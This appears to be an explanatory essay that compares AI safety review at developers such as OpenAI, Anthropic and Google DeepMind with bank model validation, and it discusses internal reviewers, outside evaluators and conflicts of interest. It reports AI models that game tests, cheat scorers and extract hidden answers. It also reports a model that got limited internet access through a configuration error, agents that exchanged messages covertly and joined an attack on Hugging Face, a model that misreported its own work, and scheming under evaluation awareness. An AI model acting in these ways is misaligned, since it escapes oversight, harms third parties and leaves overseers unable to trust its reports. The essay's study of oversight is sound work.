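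Reviews triggered by gains in capability would work only if developers could measure capability well. OpenAI favors combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without triggering a review, unless the other tests detected the change.

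### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Validators who back-test against bond prices don't face this problem, because the test doesn't affect the prices.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a way to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its developers' intentions while secretly pursuing something else. They measured how often models took "covert actions," in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. In more than 180 test environments that differed from the training ones, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

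The researchers also altered the models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made these actions less common. Training against scheming had also made the models more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Ordinary training to make models more capable also increased this awareness.

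The effect on a test result could be large. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. Its measured rate is 0.4%, the same as o3's after training. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will act covertly in 3.6% of them, nine times the measured rate. Running 300,000 tests instead of 300 won't fix this, because the extra tests only make the estimate of the 0.4% rate more precise.

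A more recent OpenAI study, described in December 2026, complicates this. It looked at models that often "metagame," meaning they reason about being tested and adjust their behavior, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI calls this somewhat surprising and suggests that a model's behavior may depend on what it thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that believes it is being graded on finishing a task might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

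So a validator can't fix the problem by assuming that real behavior is always worse than the test result. But OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. If this holds generally, the tests can still help a developer choose between two models, just as a credit score can rank applicants correctly even if it predicts too few defaults overall. The tests would be much less useful for showing that a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit.

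Developers can partly compensate for models recognizing tests by making the tests more realistic and comparing the results with real use, although more capable models get better at spotting artificial situations. OpenAI's guidelines also tell developers to track how often models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, The Indian Express reports. These thresholds depend on developers detecting when a model recognizes a test, which is harder if the model doesn't mention it in its written reasoning.

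### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

A model's behavior can make a test hard to score even when the model isn't trying to look safe. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

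When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate depended mostly on how it scored those attempts.

**METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon**

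| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a bug in a test also takes skill and could be the skill a security reviewer is worried about. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three results robust.

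Banks face a milder version of this problem when they decide whether trades made during the day count in a back-test. The Basel Committee requires them to count exceedances with and without those trades and use the higher number. An AI reviewer could likewise use the highest plausible estimate when testing for dangerous capabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer would have had to admit that the test gave no reliable upper limit and ask for other evidence.

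METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond existing models, and concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well have been correct, but it was an expert judgment that the time-horizon test did little to support.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch more serious problems too. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected incidents therefore proves neither progress nor concealment. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the two apart, and traditional pre-release tests don't provide that access.

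### Limits on models that nobody can back-test

Bankers could reply that they also use models they can't back-test, such as models of extreme loan losses, and make up for it with limits and other controls. A limit on the size of a trading position, for example, works whether or not the VaR model is right.

The same approach can work for AI models during training and testing. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it restricts what models can access during research and disconnects the computers they run on from the internet. If the barriers hold, an agent can't attack another company's website, and the developer doesn't need to know how often it would try.

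Unlike a trading position, an AI agent may find a way around its limits. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

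Containment and monitoring therefore need validation as well. They are easier to validate than the model's intentions, because testers can set agents a clear goal, such as reaching the internet, and count how often they succeed. But future agents may get past a barrier that stops current ones, so developers have to repeat the tests with each more capable model.

The bankers' reply is weakest once a model is on sale. A trading desk can still make money with a smaller position, but many customers buy an AI agent because it can use the internet and their files, so cutting off that access would remove most of its value. Banks can also hold capital to absorb a loss, but no reserve can undo the release of a dangerous pathogen. If a model could plausibly cause harm on that scale and its developer can neither contain it nor show that the risk is tiny, the bank practice that fits best is to keep the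 model out of use until the problem is fixed.

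## Independent review inside an AI developer

If a developer can neither contain a dangerous model nor show that the risk is tiny, someone has to keep the model out of use, and that person usually works for the company that paid to train it. Bank validators were in a similar position. The three lines of defense are one way to organize their counterparts at an AI developer.

### Researchers, safety reviewers and auditors

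Suppose a developer has trained a coding agent. The research and product teams are the developer's first line of defense. They chose the training tasks and want to sell the agent, so they are accountable for what it does. The second line is a separate safety-review team, which runs its own tests, records the agent's limits and can hold back the release or restrict the agent's access to other computers. Internal auditors, the third line, report to the board. They check whether the reviewers ran the tests that the company promised in its safety framework, and whether engineers switched on the monitoring that the reviewers required.

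Safety staff don't automatically belong to the second line, so a company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and have no validators. An engineer who trains the agent to refuse dangerous requests is one of its builders, however much she cares about safety. She is a poor judge of whether the training worked, for the same reasons that a scorecard's developer is a poor judge of the scorecard.

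In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines. He argued that doing so could help them find gaps in their risk coverage, manage risks more effectively and give boards a better view of what managers are doing. Gaps can easily arise without anyone being careless. For example, a research team may test an agent during training and a product team may test the version that customers get, while nobody tests the version that employees use for months between training and release. The proposal doesn't address the complaint that nobody has properly tested the three lines at banks.

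Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, focused on the third line, internal audit. He pointed out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and unnoticed, that models can spread quickly and are hard to control after release, and that developers didn't seem to follow best practices in risk governance. Auditors can tell the board when the people who test a model aren't doing it properly, although they can't make the model more predictable.

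Schuett also named three limits of internal audit: it adds friction, senior managers can capture it, and its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practices. Anthropic (2026) describes a review that illustrates the third limit. In 2024 the company checked how well it had followed its own safety framework. It found that one set of evaluations was three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. A reviewer could find the delay by checking dates, but would need to know how to evaluate models to notice that the techniques were missing. The missing techniques mattered more than the delay because leaving them out can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

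Capture is harder to prevent if the auditors are employees, but an outside audit firm would need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this trade-off between information security and independence as one of four main design questions. The others are how much technical access auditors get, how often they audit, and what they examine besides individual models. The last question matters because a developer can test each model properly and still have nobody responsible for deciding what to do about a bad result.

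### What reviewers can stop at Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, staff experts assess the risks from the company's models every three to six months and draft a Risk Report. Other employees check the draft for gaps and weak methods. Their comments go with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to choose some of the company's directors.

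The employees who criticize a report can't block anything, but the board gets their comments as well as management's conclusion. This is a useful safeguard because directors can see whether management overruled a serious objection, though normally only after the decision has been made.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations. The equivalent in a bank would be one official writing the validation rules, approving the models and hearing complaints about the approvals. Anthropic reduces this conflict of interest by requiring that a board member also receive any report about the officer's conduct.

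The officer may have a stake in the models too. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company gave the post in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. He took over from another co-founder, the chief technology officer. A chief scientist has the competence and influence that effective challenge requires, but he is less likely to be objective about research he helped to lead.

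Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 partly because it thought that pausing while others continued could let the least careful developers set the pace. The marginal risk argument may be right, but it is convenient for a company that wants to release a model, so it makes sense to require higher approval. However, management writes the report and can choose which argument to emphasize, which weakens the safeguard.

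Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a third line is a review by an outside firm about once a year. The review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. A bank's auditors had the same limitation when they found complete documentation for a bad model.

The August *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may catch mistakes people miss, but it is a poor independent reviewer of whether models like itself are safe. Anthropic's policy says that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

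### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it judges whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, much like a trading desk that rates the importance of its own VaR model. The company considers the threshold met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation and seems likely to accelerate further. Its policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

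Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 to clarify that it would not count as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed constant. Its stated reason was that a constant pace might not turn into an accelerating one. Silicon Valley Bank also had a reason for changing its deposit assumption, but Anthropic at least published its change in a log that outsiders could read and criticize.

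In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but disagreed with the company about where it stood, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and had written the day before that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't always recognized faster progress immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

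These judgments are difficult, and Anthropic may have made them honestly. But a company that is slow to notice that a threshold has been crossed also delays the extra review that would help it notice. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review whatever management concludes, which partly solves the problem if the trustees know when to request one.

Critics disagree about how much the arrangement restricts the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, but pointed out that they still largely rely on self-reporting. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credited the policy with creating points at which executives, the board or the trust could veto a major advance, but observed that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. Anthropic issued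 five versions of the policy between late February and early July 2026. Not all the changes favored management; one gave the trust its power to request reviews.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, but The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that management makes the final decisions. OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also commits to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability, even during development. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a board committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

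Google DeepMind gives its internal councils a clearer veto on paper. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, led one such body, the AGI Safety Council, in 2025. Like Anthropic's chief scientist, he had both knowledge and a personal stake.

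**Who can stop a model at three developers**

| Developer | Reviewers | What the reviewers can stop | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts and internal critics | Nothing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer can withhold approval | The chief executive and the officer; it is unclear what happens if these two disagree |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Nothing; it makes recommendations | Management, though a board committee can delay a release |
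| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | General release of a model with a critical capability | Unclear |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring three lines of defence. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Its safety chapter asks signatories to assign four responsibilities. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and should not also run research or product development. An internal audit head or similar person provides assurance, and a committee of the board or another independent body oversees everything.

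Under the Code's model, a chief scientist could not hold that monitoring role, though he could still approve risk reports in another capacity. The Code describes the monitoring executive's duties but doesn't give her a right to block a release, so a developer could appoint a separate risk officer and ignore her advice. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Publishing how often management rejected the advisory group's recommendations would be more informative.

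### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Bank supervisors wanted validators to show evidence of their influence, and OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks like that kind of evidence. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on September 28, shortly before the planned launch.

The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών για την ασφάλεια* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has presented new models in the past. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model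 within its limits and making it persistent enough to get past obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy," but it was worse at staying within its authority and at telling users honestly what it had done.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Jain explained the reasons to the press, but Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and Reporter.gr both attribute the decision to the company. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether any executive objected or whether the board's committee took part. If Jain's team stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted, her reviewers have a lot of influence. If he instead canceled the launch himself after reading the test results, the case shows that he was cautious on this occasion and found the tests useful.

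OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back. Customers will eventually notice an agent that misreports its own work, so product managers might also have objected to the fault. The company had been under scrutiny since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also had other products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and planned to release more models soon.

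Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's reviewers are strong enough to stop a launch. She believes that a company with strong reviewers would have shelved this model 90% of the time, and that a company with weak ones would have shelved it 60% of the time anyway, for commercial reasons. The decision to shelve it should raise her estimate only from 50% to 60%. If she thought a company with weak reviewers would have shelved it just 10% of the time, her estimate would rise to 90%. A refusal is much better evidence of strong reviewers when the company had little other reason to refuse, as with a model that customers loved but that could help a terrorist.

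The decision also applied only to release. Jain said that OpenAI has an extremely high bar when it ships a model to users. It is unclear whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, which matters because an agent can do damage from inside the company.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for it. His argument applies whoever at OpenAI made the decision, because even the most independent internal reviewer works for an organization that can replace her. A defender of internal review could answer that somebody at the company will always see the test results first, so it is worth ensuring that person's refusal carries weight, whatever outsiders do.

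### Who bears the harm

JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on trades whose risk its new VaR model understated, and its shareholders bore most of the loss. A validator who had blocked the model and made the bank cut its positions would have saved shareholders many times her salary. The owners of an AI developer would bear a much smaller share of the harm from an AI-assisted pandemic.

Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 billion but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its owners can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. The release therefore gives them an expected gain of $4 billion, but leaving aside the benefits to customers, it is an expected loss of $5 billion for society as a whole.

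Now suppose that a stronger review would halve the risk but cost $2 billion in delayed sales. It would prevent $5 billion of expected damage, so it would be worth doing for the world as a whole. But the developer's owners would save only $0.5 billion, so they would rather skip it, even if they are neither wicked nor careless. A review team with excellent tests might therefore find that nobody wants to pay for them.

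Banks differ from AI developers in degree. Outsiders can lose money when a bank fails, as the deposit insurance fund did with Silicon Valley Bank. But capital requirements make a bank's shareholders absorb losses first, and supervisors can raise those requirements when a model performs badly. AI developers face no capital requirement for catastrophic harm, and a $10 trillion disaster would exceed any reserve they could plausibly hold.

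Developers have some selfish reasons to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that responsible practices attract employees and that competitors then copy them. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He has an obvious interest in this theory, but it is plausible for practices that recruits can see. A job applicant can read a published risk report, but she will struggle to find out whether the company's reviewers can stop a release. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also causes a race to the bottom.

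Amodei proposes that laws keep companies liable for damage they cause through a lack of care, even if they followed AI regulations, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Liability would give internal reviewers a stronger argument in disputes with management. But in the example it could recover at most $1 trillion of the $10 trillion, so it would work better for moderate harms than for the worst ones. He also wants authorities to be able to block training, internal use or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk. This remedy doesn't depend on how much money the developer has.

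### Scarce experts, shares and deadlines

A developer also has to find strong reviewers, and many of the people who know how a frontier model can go wrong learned it by building one. Mynavi News reports that in 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. These employees probably understand the models better than most outsiders could. But someone who has just changed teams may have to review a training method she designed, or may hope to return to her old team.

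The simplest remedy is to bar people from reviewing their own recent work and to offer reviewers a career path that doesn't require returning to the research team. Another is to give employees of outside organizations internal access. Anthropic did this in October when it gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

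Pay is a more awkward problem because AI companies often pay employees partly in shares. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its framework, offering $555,000 a year plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, is one of the company's founders, and founders usually own large stakes.

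Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and stood at about $99 at the end of the month. A reviewer with 20,000 shares would have owned nearly $2 million in stock, and a 10% fall after a canceled release would have cost her almost $200,000. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and their superiors, from having any financial interest in the company, but it sets no such rule for the employees who write or approve the reports.

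A developer could pay its reviewers entirely in cash, though it might have to pay them a lot because their colleagues could become rich from shares. It could instead give them shares that they can't sell for several years, so that they lose money if a model they approved causes a scandal. But this only helps with harms that lower the share price, so the main conflict between the reviewers' interests and those of outsiders would remain. Cash is probably better for the few people with the power to approve or refuse a model.

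Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although his essay also contained other news. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but staff seem to have had a lot of security work left to do under the original deadline.

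Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that researchers can study the new model first. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. The Federal Reserve's stress-test reviewers had two months for their initial reviews and still ran out of time, though AI evaluators can run many tests at once. The waiting period applies only to research that makes the next model more capable, so it doesn't by itself give reviewers more time before a release.

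Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January 2027, and to delay further if its safety and security improvements are inadequate by then. With new public shareholders watching, that decision could test its reviewers' influence better than GPT-6.1 Astra did at OpenAI. Outsiders would learn most if Anthropic recorded the reviewers' recommendation before the executives decided, then published both the recommendation and the decision.

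## Outside reviewers of AI developers

An outside reviewer doesn't hope for a promotion at the company she reviews and usually doesn't own its shares, so she avoids some of the conflicts of interest that internal reviewers face. But she may be reluctant to upset a company that chose her, pays her or controls what she can see. Banks deal with three kinds of outsiders who differ in these respects.

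### Consultants, auditors and examiners

When a bank hires a consulting firm to validate its value-at-risk (VaR) model, the bank's managers choose the firm, pay it, decide which files it sees and receive its report. If the firm finds that a correlation in the model is wrong, the managers can fix the model, dispute the finding or hire a different firm the next year.

A financial-statement auditor checks whether a company's published accounts are accurate. The company pays her too, but at a listed US company the board's audit committee appoints her and the law restricts her financial and family ties to the client. Her opinion is also public, so investors and lenders will know if she refuses to endorse the accounts.

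Examiners work for a government agency. They can demand nearly any document, and their agency can ultimately issue a legal order. Banks pay for much of this supervision, for example through fees to the OCC, just as they pay for consultants, so the source of the money doesn't explain why examiners are more independent. It matters more that a bank can't choose its examiners, limit what they read or dismiss them when it dislikes their findings.

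**Outside reviewers of banks and AI developers**

| Reviewer | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer can see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant validating a bank's model | The bank's managers | The bank | What the bank provides | The bank decides |
| Financial-statement auditor | The board's audit committee | The company | Records and staff relevant to the accounts | A critical public opinion |
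| Bank examiner | A government agency | The agency, partly from fees on banks | Nearly everything | A private demand, a poor rating or a legal order |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic invites METR | METR's donors | What Anthropic provides | METR publishes on agreed terms, and Anthropic decides |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with some exceptions | METR publishes, subject to narrow redactions, and Anthropic decides |

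Today's AI evaluators mostly resemble consultants. METR differs from an ordinary consultant because it publishes its reviews and doesn't charge for them. This gives it some of an auditor's influence, though it lacks an examiner's legal power.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk," the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the unredacted and redacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

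In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions. Bank supervisors wanted validators to point to cases in which a bank had changed a model or its use. A revised report is weaker evidence of a reviewer's influence, because a company can improve its argument without changing the model.

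METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. That isn't the same as finding that the risk was high, just as a bank validator might reject the evidence for a correlation of 0.92 without knowing the right figure. The validator could then recommend against using the model, but METR could only publish its criticism, and by then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

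These reviews vary a lot in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers wrote that they hadn't changed any conclusions. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Readers also can't tell from the published reviews whether a company has vetoed others.

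Anthropic allowed METR much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the project, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed employees and used internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

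This access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2," and added in the private version that the speedup plausibly did exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. 1.97 is nearly 2, but a reader of the public version might have imagined 1.3. No outsider could have corrected that impression without seeing the private report.

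Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. His argument is reasonable, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion.

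Bank supervision is even more secretive, but secrecy hampers an examiner less because she can order a bank to fix a model without showing anyone else the evidence. METR can only try to persuade readers, which becomes harder as the company redacts more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but some discovered they could exchange messages through a shared system for installing software.

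In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Many were about how to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the data they needed, but they wanted to get around a check they expected on how they had obtained it, which OpenAI hadn't implemented.

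OpenAI used outsiders in two of the roles above. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that advisers including CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped the company check key findings and identify improvements, which is a consultant's job. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior separately and published their own report. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to verify it.

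The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. After they asked how the company had compiled the data it gave them and pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided a fuller set. This is a clear success for outside review because the investigators' objections improved the evidence.

OpenAI decided which dates the investigators would examine. The investigation also excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why the company had failed to prevent it. A bank examiner would probably be more interested in the company's failure.

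The investigators were also short of time. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If all three had worked ten hours a day during their six days at OpenAI, they would have had about eight minutes for each. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the data, and acknowledged that these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. The investigators wrote that, except where they said so, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood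 by their conclusions. Bank examiners don't have this worry because banks have to let them in.

METR has proposed that companies investigate the most serious incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Unless the law requires such investigations, a company can decide that an embarrassing incident isn't serious enough for one.

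### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. OpenAI agreed to the idea days later and endorsed "editorial independence" for evaluators.

On October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Firmer evidence comes from an existing contract that Reuters saw, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

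On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work under much better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' neural networks. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the removed material.

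METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but have similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after that review. Starting cautiously with an unfamiliar partner is reasonable, but it means a new evaluator has to please Anthropic before it can publish criticism without the company's approval.

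According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has also arranged the work with Apollo Research and Goodfire described earlier. It is unclear whether any of these reviewers has access as broad as METR's at Anthropic.

The METR team embedded at Anthropic resembles bank examiners in where it works and how much it can read, but its authority is very different. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." Anthropic conceded that the comparison with banking is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes.

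METR can influence Anthropic even without formal authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, METR could say so publicly, and investors in the newly listed company would probably notice. Auditors have similar influence, since an auditor's resignation alarms shareholders even when the auditor has no power to change the accounts. The threat of a public break is much less useful in everyday disputes, because METR would lose its access by carrying it out.

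### Codes, state bills and the White House accord

Legislators could give outside evaluators the powers that developers haven't granted them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, in addition to running their own tests. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable while experts are scarce, but it also gives developers an incentive not to search very hard.

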